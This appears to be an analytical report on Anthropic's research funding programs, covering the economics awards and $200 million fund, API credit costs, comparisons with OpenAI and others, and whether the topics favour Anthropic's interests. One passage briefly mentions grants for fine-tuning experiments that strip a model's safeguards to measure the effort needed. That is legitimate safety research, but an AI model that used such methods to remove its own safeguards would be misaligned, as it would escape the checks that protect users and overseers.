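Some of the symposium's proposals were meant for almost any scenario. Abigail Ball of American Compass, a conservative think tank, presented a plan to pay employers who create formal trainee positions. Ball and a colleague, Oren Cass, suggested $10,000 a year, paid for from existing subsidies for higher education. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center proposed changing tax rules that favor spending on equipment over spending on people. A US company can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but faces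 restrictions when it deducts training. Tax-free educational assistance is also limited to $5,250, so a worker whose employer pays $8,000 for a course may owe tax on the remaining $2,750.

For a moderate scenario, in which many people lose jobs or wages, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a program modeled on US aid for workers displaced by foreign trade. It could start at about $700 million a year, enough to give 70,000 people $10,000 each but a million people only $700 each, so Mittal and Manning wanted a way to enlarge it as displacement grew. The ideas for the most disruptive scenario included national investment funds that would give citizens a stake in AI companies.

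At least one of the nine categories suited Anthropic, which had long called for faster permits for data centers and power lines. In another, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed studying taxes on the tokens that AI companies sell. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its revenue.

### London and the European extension

The second symposium took place at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) on November 5, 2025. LSE (2025) issued a call for proposals in August, with a deadline of September 12 and the same 18-month test. The university and Anthropic chose the speakers together. Anthropic announced no similar arrangement with an outside institution for the research awards.

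LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities needed to maximise AI's economic benefits* (2025) names three of the presenters: Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, Anna Valero of LSE and Maximilian Kasy of Oxford. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, presented findings from the Index. The afternoon's three roundtables covered automation and the labor market, taxes and social insurance, and governments' ability to measure what AI is doing. Measurement matters because a government that can't tell how many companies use AI will have trouble knowing when to act.

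Anthropic used the event to extend the program to the UK and Europe. It offered grants and API credits to researchers there, planned further forums and promised more detailed data on European use of Claude. Albergotti had described the awards as global from the start, so the extension may have done more to publicize the program to individual researchers than to make them newly eligible.

The data were more clearly an addition. Anthropic reported that people in Germany used Claude especially heavily, relative to the population, to calibrate and repair equipment. In France, requests for information about dining, shopping and nightlife were four times the global average.

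### Who received the money

Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the research award recipients. No confirmed recipient has been found in university news, economists' CVs or working paper acknowledgments, and no finished study that credits the program has been found either. Anthropic probably did make some awards, since it later wrote about what it had learned from managing them, but their number, size and subjects are unknown.

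The absence of names is surprising because Anthropic named its symposium awardees and economists usually disclose who pays for their work. The American Economic Association's journals, for example, require authors to report support totaling $10,000 or more over three years from a party with an interest in the research. Even the smallest Economic Futures award would meet that threshold if Anthropic counted as such a party.

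Timing may be part of the explanation. Recipients of the first awards, in August 2025, would have owed findings by about February 2026, and later recipients later that year. Economics journals often take more than a year to publish a paper. Working papers appear sooner, but Anthropic asked recipients only to "present and share" their results and did not specify a public paper, so a talk at a private workshop might have been enough.

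A list of recipients would have been useful even without the studies. If Anthropic had named 30 recipients and only 12 had published, for example, readers could have asked the other 18 what they found. Researchers are often slower to write up a study that finds no effect, so the published papers alone could make AI's influence on jobs look larger than it is.

### Why Anthropic gave up small grants

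On July 22, 2026, Anthropic said in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* that it had found it hard to "scale capacity to manage many small grants at once". The $200 million fund that replaced the awards would make no direct grants below $1 million, 20 times the old maximum.

The complaint is believable. A $10,000 grant needs a review, a contract and a payment, just as a large one does, and Anthropic had also promised each recipient help with its data. If each award took 40 hours of staff time, 50 of them would occupy one employee for a year. Even if a single $2.5 million grant took five times as long to manage as a small one, it would use only a tenth of those hours.

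Anthropic could have hired that employee, though, or paid a university to run the competition. It left open a similar arrangement in the new fund by expressing interest in partners that could expand a program of effective small pilots. A doctoral student with a good idea but no backing from a large institution would need such a partner to come forward.

The verdict was also about Anthropic's workload rather than the research. The company did not say how many recipients finished on time or give any examples of a result that had influenced a policy. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the small grants were poor value or merely inconvenient.

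Researchers could still apply when Anthropic announced the European extension in November 2025. The awards page now carries the notice "We are not currently accepting applications" but does not include the date applications closed. The program's main page, *Economic Futures*, describes only the new fund.

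## The $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic announced a $200 million research fund to replace its small economics grants. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced the fund together with the Economic Policy Framework (EPF), a set of proposals for how the US government should respond if AI disrupts the labor market. The announcement also included $150 million for Claude Corps, a national fellowship whose host organizations each get $10,000 and free use of Claude (Fortune, 2026).

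Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with the same title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that day. He argues that governments have usually had to trade some growth for more equality, and that AI could leave the economy stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He would accept the inefficiency of policies that slow job losses, because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset it. Research supported by the fund could help measure how inefficient those policies are.

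Others were making similar proposals that week. In *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, Huamani (2026) noted that OpenAI had just set out its own goals for sharing the gains from AI, and that President Trump planned to ask AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Huamani described the $200 million as an initial investment and found few details of how Anthropic would spend it.

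### The policy framework behind the fund

The EPF covers three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the national figure looks normal, but skills may be losing their value faster than workers can replace them. Here Anthropic (2026) recommends investment accounts for every American, training grants, and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. At about 10%, the government would expand unemployment benefits and give extra help to the industries losing the most jobs.

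At the third level, unemployment rises above any historical peak, possibly while the economy produces more than ever. Anthropic isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case, but it names candidates, such as a universal basic income and new taxes on capital gains or AI use, and says it will invest in research to evaluate them.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the evidence for its milder proposals is mixed. American research suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work soon enough to pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has had uneven results, while short programs with ties to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Tax credits for companies that keep their workers can save jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up unproductive companies.

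A policy that helps now might also do harm later. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human labor, Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures, because they would tie people's income to employment just when the government needed to loosen that tie. An experiment that succeeds with unemployment near 5% may therefore be a poor guide to what a government should do at 15%.

### Who can apply, and for how much

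On July 22, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published the research agenda that defined the fund. The company plans to support mainly projects of $5 million to $30 million, and might pay more for a well-planned project with unusual potential. At those sizes, $200 million would cover about 7 to 40 projects. The agenda doesn't divide the total among its priorities or set a period for spending it.

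Experiments on earnings are expensive because earnings vary so much from person to person that researchers need many participants to detect an effect. Suppose a training course raises annual pay by $1,500, and participants' pay typically differs from the average by $20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the raise, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group. If the course costs $5,000 a person, training one group would cost $14 million.

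Universities, research institutes and policy research organizations can apply. So can nonprofits, if they have a record of running large field experiments. An individual researcher may lead a project, but an institution has to submit the proposal. Applicants can come from any country, although Anthropic says its suggestions are "somewhat US-centric".

The fund covers a narrower range of subjects than the small awards of 2025, which supported research on both AI's economic effects and possible responses to them. The new fund is almost entirely about responses. For example, a study using payroll records to see whether companies had stopped hiring beginners would be hard to fit into its agenda. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities but is less likely to fund them.

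### The five priorities

Anthropic lists several types of project under each priority. The experiments below are hypothetical versions of one type from each list.

#### AI in the workplace

According to Anthropic, the existing evidence on how companies introduce AI is observational and short-term. Companies that introduce it carefully may also be better managed in general, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains their results. Anthropic would fund field experiments that choose at random how AI is introduced, including comparisons between AI systems that workers helped design and systems that managers imposed.

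An insurance company might have 200 claims offices with 20 employees each. In 100 of them, chosen by lottery, managers decide which tasks the AI will handle. In the other 100, a committee of claims handlers decides, with the same software and budget. The researchers assign whole offices because colleagues copy each other's habits. But people in the same office tend to resemble each other, which reduces how much the researchers can learn from each employee. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between offices, the 4,000 employees provide only as much information as about 1,400 unrelated people would.

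For two years the researchers record how many claims each office settles, how many mistakes it makes, what it pays and who resigns. They also occasionally have employees handle a few claims without AI, because a beginner who always lets the software decide may never learn to recognize a suspicious claim.

If output rose equally in both groups but beginners learned more in the offices with committees, a government that subsidizes retraining could require employers to involve their workers. If the committees only caused delays, the government could leave the choice to managers. Researchers would need to check either conclusion at other companies, since a company willing to reorganize its offices by lottery is not typical.

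#### Retraining and transitions

A training program that succeeds with 200 places may not succeed with 20,000, because it can no longer hire only the best instructors and pick only the most motivated applicants. Anthropic suggests testing this with a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected programs for its job seekers to see how the programs would cope with a major disruption.

The state could divide its territory into 40 local job markets and hold two lotteries. The first would pick 20 of the markets for the drill, and the second would offer training to half of the eligible job seekers in those 20. State payroll records would then show what everyone earns over the next two years.

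The second lottery would be misleading without the first. Suppose that people who got a place earn $3,000 a year more than people in the same area who didn't, but that the people who missed out earn $1,500 less than similar job seekers in the 20 areas without a drill, because graduates took jobs that those people would otherwise have had. The graduates are then only $1,500 better off than they would have been, and an equal number of people are $1,500 worse off, so the average gain is zero.

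A state that got this result would do better to spend its money on creating jobs or supporting incomes. If the people who missed out had lost nothing, the state could expand the program more confidently in a real crisis, and it would already know how long it takes to find the instructors.

Anthropic also proposes experiments on early careers. If AI takes over the simple tasks that junior employees learn from, employers may need apprenticeships or rotations to train future experts.

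#### Income support

American unemployment insurance is designed for people who will soon find another job. Anthropic cites research showing that extended benefits did little to discourage job hunting in the Great Recession and the pandemic, and that household spending falls sharply once benefits run out. But employers started hiring again after both recessions.

Anthropic would fund pilots that pay people enough to live on, for a long time and without conditions. A pilot might start with 1,000 people who have lost work in occupations exposed to AI and use a lottery to choose 400 of them to receive $2,000 a month for three years. The other 600 would get $50 a month for answering the same surveys. The payments alone would cost $29.9 million, almost the top of Anthropic's usual range, and the researchers would still need salaries.

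The agenda's list of outcomes to measure is unusually broad. It covers work and spending, but also family stability, children's development, civic participation and how recipients organize their time. A government considering a permanent basic income would want to know whether people stop looking for work, and whether those who stop find something else worth doing.

Even at this cost, the pilot could miss modest effects. If half of the comparison group had jobs, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in employment of about 9 percentage points, but might easily miss a difference of 5. The recipients would also know that the money stops after three years, and most of their neighbors would still be working. Many recipients would keep a job for those reasons, and might behave differently if the income were permanent and jobs were scarce.

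#### Worker stakes in AI growth

Anthropic calls its proposed investment accounts "pre-distributive" because people would own a share of the economy before AI's gains arrive, instead of relying on the government to tax and redistribute them later. A federal program already opens such accounts at birth. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and to workers in the most exposed occupations, and to let people withdraw money for retraining or relocation. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow shares in AI companies as well.

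A randomized trial could compare these designs. Researchers would randomly assign 6,000 bookkeepers and customer service agents to four equal groups. The first group would receive $2,000 in an index fund, locked for five years. The second would receive the same amount but could spend it on a course or a move. The third would have a locked account that holds AI shares, and the fourth would get no account. The accounts would cost $9 million in total, and the researchers would track everyone's training, job changes and earnings.

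If the people who could withdraw money trained more and later earned more, the government would have a good argument for flexible accounts. If they spent all the money on courses that didn't help their careers, locked accounts would be safer.

Researchers would learn much less from the trial about AI shares. In theory the shares work as insurance, since they would probably rise most in a future where AI replaces many workers. But all 1,500 people in that group would own the same shares over the same five years, so their accounts would do well or badly together, and the result would be little help in predicting the five years after that.

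At 6% a year, a $2,000 account would also grow to only about $3,600 after ten years, which is less than many people earn in a month. Anthropic concedes in the EPF that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, but argues that governments should start them early because they need time to grow.

The agenda's other ideas under this heading include pilots in which data centers pay regular dividends to local residents, and comparisons of different taxes on profits from AI. Researchers can't easily assign corporate taxes by lottery, so the tax studies would need other methods.

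#### Public investment

Governments could respond to job losses by hiring people to do useful work. Anthropic wants to know how this compares with other public spending and with giving people money. One of its suggestions is a guaranteed-jobs pilot similar to the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put unemployed young men to work on public land during the Great Depression, but with a wider range of jobs.

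The pilot might recruit 900 people who have been out of work for more than a year. It would offer 300 of them a one-year job in an after-school program at $35,000, give another 300 the same amount in monthly payments with no work requirement, and leave the rest with existing services. The wages and payments would cost $21 million. A separate lottery would decide which 60 of 120 interested schools get the workers, so researchers could also measure what the children gain.

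A year after the money stops, the researchers compare the three groups' employment, health and wellbeing, and the two sets of schools' attendance and test scores. If the people with jobs were no better off than the people with cash, a government would have to justify the program by its benefits to the schools. Anthropic acknowledges in the EPF that it favors such jobs partly because of a value judgment, that work gives people something income alone does not. The cash group would let researchers test part of that judgment.

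### Pilots and early results

Anthropic wants large randomized controlled trials (RCTs), but it also accepts pilots without a randomly chosen comparison group. It thinks the world may be entering an unprecedented period, in which the best solutions could be ones nobody has tried, and that RCTs alone might add only incremental evidence on some questions.

An RCT works best when there is already a program to test. One of the agenda's suggestions is a regional authority that would coordinate training, public services and infrastructure in a community where AI is displacing many workers. Its staff might spend the first year learning which local agencies will cooperate. With only one authority in one region, there would also be nothing to assign by lottery.

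The results of such a pilot are hard to interpret. If unemployment in the region fell from 9% to 7%, the authority might have helped, or a large employer might have moved in. Researchers could compare the region with similar ones, but the answer could depend on which regions they chose. A pilot can show convincingly that a program is unworkable or costs three times as much as planned, but it is weaker evidence that a program works. That limitation matters here because Anthropic is especially interested in pilots that could be "scaled up dramatically".

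Anthropic also wants grantees to share what they are learning at key milestones, because AI could change society faster than researchers normally publish. Findings published years after a state starts losing jobs would come too late to help it respond.

Early results can be misleading. People earn less while they are in a classroom, so a good retraining program may look like a failure after six months. Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test a program that has no effect at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% standard each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect at least once. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Anthropic's agenda doesn't include such a rule, but its grant contracts could.

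### Selection and awards

The agenda directs applicants to a separate request for proposals. Neither the agenda nor the fund's main page explains how Anthropic will choose among proposals, names any outside reviewers or gives a deadline. In late November, the fund's main page listed the five priorities but no grants.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced any awards. In June it promised to share more soon about a "first pilot program", but the July agenda did not identify one. The delay isn't alarming yet, because a university that wants to run an experiment with 200 offices or with a state government needs months to negotiate with its partners before it can submit a credible budget.

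### The dispute over the $1 million floor

Anthropic will not directly fund anything below $1 million, which rules out most of the people the 2025 program was for. Two economists at a small college rarely need that much, and padding a $60,000 study to reach the minimum would waste money. Small teams can also try odd ideas cheaply. A funder with $10 million could back 200 studies at $50,000 each and accept that most will find nothing, or back one or two large experiments and hope it chose well.

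Anthropic replies, in part, that it has always considered big external projects important and thinks it can do the most good with large grants. The sample sizes needed in earnings experiments support this view, since a trial with 100 people would usually be too small to detect a realistic effect.

In the rest of the reply, Anthropic explains that it has limited capacity to manage small grants, so it is open to partners that would run small pilots. A university could take $5 million, or 2.5% of the $200 million fund, and give 100 teams $50,000 each, less its own costs. But Anthropic's offer concerns pilots, so it is unclear whether a partner could also support small studies of existing data, which many economists with little money do.

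OpenAI's call for economic research proposals offers $25,000 per project plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, for a total of $70,000 over six months. Researchers also get access to OpenAI's usage data under a confidentiality agreement. To keep small projects manageable, OpenAI has the visiting researcher or the assistant do the hands-on analysis rather than its own economists. Anthropic could likewise have reduced the help it promised its 2025 recipients instead of ending the awards.

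Large grants also make a research group more dependent on its funder. A center that hires 15 people with a $20 million grant has more to lose from offending the funder than an economist who spent $20,000 on data. O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, calls the social sciences "funding-starved" and asks what they will lose by taking Anthropic's $200 million.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

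Anthropic has suggested that $200 million might not be enough. On October 18, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic gave AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could address, and wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" than the research it was already funding.

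Zawya reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round earlier in 2026, which would make the 5% stake worth about $48 billion, or 240 times the research fund. Anthropic says it might use the new fund for large donations to nonprofits or for direct payments to particular groups of people. In theory, $48 billion could pay about 670,000 people $2,000 a month for three years, while a $30 million experiment could pay 400. Anthropic would first have to turn the shares into cash, and selling that many could lower their price.

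The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company's value reached $1.5 trillion, the fund could hold 7% of the shares, worth $105 billion. Anthropic said that the new fund and other commitments would together direct about 20% of its shares to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches employees' donations of shares.

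Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country. But it has not promised a particular amount for displaced workers or economic research, and as sole owner it can change the fund's priorities without needing the approval of independent trustees.

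## The programs compared: money, credits, selection and disclosure

Anthropic has published a maximum award for most of its research programs, but an overall budget only for the economics ones. It does not appear to have published a full list of research grantees for any of them.

| Program | Date | Form of support | Size of award | Stated total | Who may apply | Who decides | Recipients named? |
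|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluations | July 2024 | Funding and staff advice | Unknown | None | Outside organizations | Anthropic | No, though Epoch AI discloses a 2024 pilot |
| AI for Science | May 2025 | API credits | Up to $20,000 over six months | None | Researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions | Anthropic | A few |
| Economic Futures research awards | June 2025 | Cash and API credits | $10,000 to $50,000 in cash, plus $5,000 in credits | $10 million, which also covers symposia | Individual researchers | Anthropic | No |
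| Rare disease grants | July 2026 | API credits | Up to $50,000 over six months | None | Scientists and young biotech companies | Anthropic | No |
| AI for Science, expanded | August 2026 | API credits | Up to $50,000 | None | Researchers in any science | Anthropic, or a partner institution | 20 partners, but few individual projects |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | June 2026 | Grants | Mainly $5 million to $30 million | $200 million | Institutions | Unknown | No awards yet |

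The $50,000 limit for the expanded AI for Science program applies to awards that Anthropic makes itself. A partner that runs its own competition can set a different limit, as the University of Toronto did.

### Maximum awards, pledges and payments

The $50,000 in Anthropic's 2026 announcements is the most one project can receive. Many projects may get less, and the figure doesn't indicate how much Anthropic will give in total.

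Anthropic has made two pledges in economics, $10 million in fall 2025 and $200 million in June 2026. It is unclear whether the second includes any money left from the first. In science, the known pledges cover only parts of the work, such as $1 million in credits for Toronto and $150 million for the Genesis Mission. Adding these figures together would mix cash with credits and single-year with multi-year funding.

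The total Anthropic has given out is unknown for every program in the table. The closest available figure is the number of AI for Science projects, which Anthropic gives only as "hundreds". If 300 projects each received the original maximum of $20,000, the credits had a face value of $6 million. If the same 300 projects received an average of $10,000 and used half of it, Anthropic supplied $1.5 million worth. Both totals are consistent with what the company has published.

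A university that receives a $20,000 grant has the money, but credits that a laboratory receives and never uses cost Anthropic almost nothing. An accurate total for a credit program would therefore count only the credits that researchers used.

The number of applicants is also unknown. At an average of 18 projects a month, Anthropic would have accepted about 300 between June 2025 and October 2026, which could be half of the people who applied or one in a hundred. Without the acceptance rate, it is hard for a scientist to judge whether to spend a week on a proposal.

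### What the credits buy

Claude Opus 5.5, which biologists can use with their credits, costs $4 per million tokens sent to the model and $20 per million tokens it writes, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. A project that mostly involves reading might send Claude nine tokens for every token it gets back, which would make the average price $5.60 per million tokens. At that price, $20,000 buys about 3.6 billion tokens and $50,000 buys about 8.9 billion.

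With $20,000 in credits, a team studying how doctors used to describe a disease could have Claude read 24,000 books of 100,000 words each and write an 11,000-word report on each one. $50,000 would cover 60,000 books. Nobody could read that many reports, so the team would probably run out of time to check Claude's work long before it ran out of credits.

Groups of agents can use credits much faster. Sacra describes a search of biological datasets in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. The search helped identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. At $5.60 per million tokens, it would have cost $1,176, so the original AI for Science maximum would cover 17 such searches and the current maximum 42.

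These numbers depend on the mix of reading and writing. The same search would have cost $840 if the agents had only read and $4,200 if they had only written. Anthropic discounts text that a program sends repeatedly, which would lower the bill. But it also charges 8 cents per hour for each active session on Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. If all 950 agents had used that service and stayed active throughout, the session charge would have been about $1,600, more than the charge for the text.

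The choice of model matters just as much. Fable 5.1, a stronger model, costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, so $50,000 buys the same amount of text from Fable as $20,000 buys from Opus. Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet model has also become a third cheaper since AI for Science opened in May 2025. Today's maximum award therefore buys nearly four times as much Sonnet text as the original one, although it is only two and a half times as large in dollars.

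### What the credits cost Anthropic

Credits cost Anthropic what it spends to provide the service. If its gross margin, the share of the sale price left after that spending, were 60%, credits would cost the company 40% of their face value, or $20,000 for $50,000 in credits.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 and its November amendment include many cost figures, but outsiders have had trouble calculating a margin from them. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained that the company reported neither the number of tokens it processed for customers nor the cost per token. They wanted regulators to require both, much as oil producers must report their average cost per barrel.

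The filing's figures give a rough upper limit on what the credits cost Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 57 cents for every dollar of revenue. Sacra cautions that this expense covers more than answering customers' requests, so it doesn't establish a gross margin. The computing for those requests must therefore have cost less than 57 cents per dollar of revenue on average. By that reasoning, $20,000 in credits costs Anthropic less than about $11,300 in computing, and $50,000 costs less than about $28,300.

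The true cost could be far lower. Palazzolo's article about the filing, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, has a much higher margin in its title. If 85% is the gross margin on API sales, $50,000 in credits costs Anthropic $7,500.

Comparing awards by their dollar amounts can be misleading. A rare disease researcher could receive up to $50,000 in credits, and an economist up to $50,000 in cash plus $5,000 in credits. At the illustrative 60% margin, the full rare disease award would cost Anthropic $20,000 and the economist's would cost $52,000, including $2,000 for the credits. For the same outlay, Anthropic could have given the rare disease researcher $20,000 in cash, which would have been better for a patient organization that needed a data manager more than a language model.

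An average margin can also misstate the cost of a little extra use. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not it fills the seats. When Anthropic has spare capacity, a scientist's free use costs it very little. But in the third quarter of 2026 it was short of capacity and spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, from 55 cents in the first half of the year, a ratio based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Credits that Anthropic gave out that summer probably cost more to supply than the average suggests.

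Anthropic may recover some of the cost of its discounts for scientific institutions. It keeps them inside the company, rather than in its new public benefit fund, because it sees "for-profit value" in them as well as a public benefit.

### The pledges and Anthropic's revenue

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million, the full amount of its economics fund, about every 26 hours. The Genesis Mission pledge, which is spread over three years, equals less than 20 hours of revenue.

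The direct awards to scientists are smaller still. "Hundreds of projects" must mean fewer than 1,000. Even if there were 900 and each had received $50,000, which the earlier rules did not allow, their total face value would be $45 million, less than six hours of revenue.

Anthropic's economics pledges have grown faster than its revenue. The $10 million pledged in fall 2025 was about 0.7% of the previous quarter's revenue, and the $200 million pledge is about 1.2% of the latest quarter's. But Anthropic hasn't set a period for spending the $200 million. If it spends the money evenly over four years, the annual amount will be $50 million, which will be a smaller share of revenue each year that revenue grows.

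The fund looks like a more serious commitment when compared with profit instead of revenue, since revenue also has to cover expenses. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Nolan. The fund equals about a fifth of the second-quarter profit. But Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments over nine months, and at that rate about 23 days of interest would cover the fund.

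Anthropic's other spending shows its priorities better than its revenue or profit does. Its third-quarter loss included a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, ten times the size of the economics fund, although Anthropic matched the donations in shares and the employees chose the charities. In 2026 Anthropic also committed an initial $100 million to its Claude Partner Network, which pays for training, technical support and joint marketing with firms that help sell Claude. No published figure for Anthropic's direct awards to scientists comes close to $100 million.

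### Similar programs at other companies

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, while Anthropic's AI for Science program currently offers up to $50,000. OpenAI's program supports research on AI itself, including misuse, fairness and whether models pursue the goals people intend, so Anthropic's separate credits for alignment researchers would be a closer match than AI for Science.

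At Opus 5.5 prices and the same mix of reading and writing, a thousand dollars would pay for about 18,000 test conversations of 10,000 tokens each. That is plenty for a graduate student measuring how often a model gives biased answers, but it would cover little testing of agents on tasks that take all day.

OpenAI's terms are also easier in some respects. The credits last 12 months, twice as long as the original AI for Science awards. OpenAI is especially interested in people with "limited financial and institutional resources", whereas AI for Science at first required applicants to belong to a research institution. But OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year, while Anthropic selected recipients monthly. OpenAI may then take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just misses a review could wait almost four months.

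Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases models anyone can download, offered up to $50,000 in credits in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic raised its general limit for scientists to the same amount. Thinking Machines Lab's credits are for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, which means training them further on new data.

Fine-tuning lets researchers do experiments that they can't do by sending requests to a finished model. For instance, they could train away a model's safeguards and measure how much effort it took. Thinking Machines Lab asked for research of this kind, including estimates of the most harm a model could do after release. The results might embarrass the lab, since it had recently released two open models. The program's subject is closer to that of Anthropic's 2024 call for evaluations than to that of AI for Science. It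 is also more transparent than the 2024 call, because applicants know how much they can ask for.

The economics programs are closer in size. OpenAI's call for proposals offered up to $70,000 per project, including pay for an assistant, while Anthropic offered up to $55,000 in cash and credits in 2025. The programs differ more in disclosure. OpenAI has published the first group chosen for its Economic Research Exchange, with 14 projects and 19 researchers. Their institutions range from the University of Chicago to Middlebury, a small Vermont college, and Seinan Gakuin University in Japan.

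OpenAI doesn't give the size of each award on that page, but anyone can look up what the 19 researchers had published before OpenAI chose them, and later check whether they published anything inconvenient for the company. Nobody can do that for the economists Anthropic paid in 2025. With its new fund, Anthropic will be far more generous than OpenAI to a university that can run a $10 million experiment, but not to an economist with a small project.

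### Public lists and annual accounts

Funders can easily publish a long list of recipients. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 American nonprofits that share its latest $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. Google.org also named all 17 organizations in its $36 million science program. The OpenAI Foundation's grants aren't for research, but recipients can use any company's tools or none, a difference from API credits that matters to researchers too.

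Concern for the safety of people who build weapons tests may justify keeping some names private, but it wouldn't prevent Anthropic from publishing totals.

Anthropic (2026) plans to publish its Public Benefit Report every year to assess its progress toward the purpose in its charter. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work" and that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Most of her examples describe what people have done with Claude. Security specialists used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses it to write reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour.

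Those results come from Claude's use in general, so they don't show how much Anthropic has given to outside researchers or what it got for the money. To show this, Anthropic would need to report four numbers a year for each program: how many people applied, how many received an award, how much cash it paid, and how much of the credit researchers used. It must already have most of these numbers, since it reviews the applications, makes the payments and meters every request to Claude.

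## Did the money favor Anthropic's own concerns?

People who say that Anthropic's grants serve Anthropic may mean that the funding leads researchers to study what interests the company and neglect other subjects, that it makes their findings about AI more favorable, or that it wins goodwill among scientists, officials and the public, even if every funded study is excellent. The calls for proposals provide a good deal of evidence about the first claim. Bias in the findings would show up only in finished studies, few of which are public.

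### The topics

Anthropic's calls follow its own documents closely. The 2024 call for evaluations began with tests for the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. AI for Science more loosely followed "Machines of Loving Grace", the essay in which Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The essay starts with health and later turns to poverty and farming in developing countries, and the program started with biology, health and farming. Anthropic has since supported more work in other sciences, but biologists had a head start of more than a year.

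The match is closest in economics. Each of the $200 million fund's five priorities corresponds to something in the Economic Policy Framework (EPF).

| Fund priority | Matching proposals in the EPF |
|---|---|
| AI in the workplace | Tax credits for employers that keep workers and move them into new roles |
| Retraining and transitions | Training grants, easier occupational licensing, better job matching |
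| Income support | Longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance, payments to people whose benefits run out |
| Worker stakes in AI growth | Investment accounts for every American, partly funded with AI shares |
| Public investment | More paid jobs in areas such as education and care |

This proves little by itself, because funders pay for what they care about. A cancer charity doesn't have to explain why it doesn't fund malaria research. Anthropic also published the documents, so applicants could see its interests. Missing subjects are more revealing, particularly those on which good research might cost Anthropic money.

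One of these is how fast companies should introduce AI. In the EPF, Anthropic says it would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, as long as the rules applied to every company. But the fund's agenda doesn't suggest studying such rules. The closest topics are tax credits for keeping workers and taxes on automation, which could indirectly slow the introduction of AI. The questions for the 2025 grants were more one-sided. Anthropic asked twice how to speed up the adoption of AI and never asked when a government should slow it.

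Market power is also missing from both the 12 topics of 2025 and the five priorities of 2026. If three or four companies end up selling the AI that every other business needs, they could charge very high prices, and Anthropic would probably be one of them. OpenAI (2026), by contrast, listed concentration, dependence on platforms and barriers to entry in its call for economic research, although the answers could hurt OpenAI as much as Anthropic. Equitable Growth (2024), a think tank that funds economists, also requested research on policies that would raise productivity while "ensuring robust competition".

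In the 2024 call, societal impacts were only one of 13 items. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar tendency across corporate AI research to focus more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that arise in use, such as bias.

Both economics programs left room for other ideas, and Anthropic later paid for research on users' wellbeing. But researchers take a list of topics as a hint about what will be funded. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that funding calls worded around technical subjects discourage researchers who study human behavior from applying. An economist who studies monopolies might look at Anthropic's priorities and apply elsewhere.

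### The recipients

Anthropic's staff chose the recipients in most of the programs, and the company has not named an outside panel for any award it makes itself. Their choices would matter even if they never asked for a particular result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds only the scientists whose views and methods suit it and does not otherwise interfere with their work.

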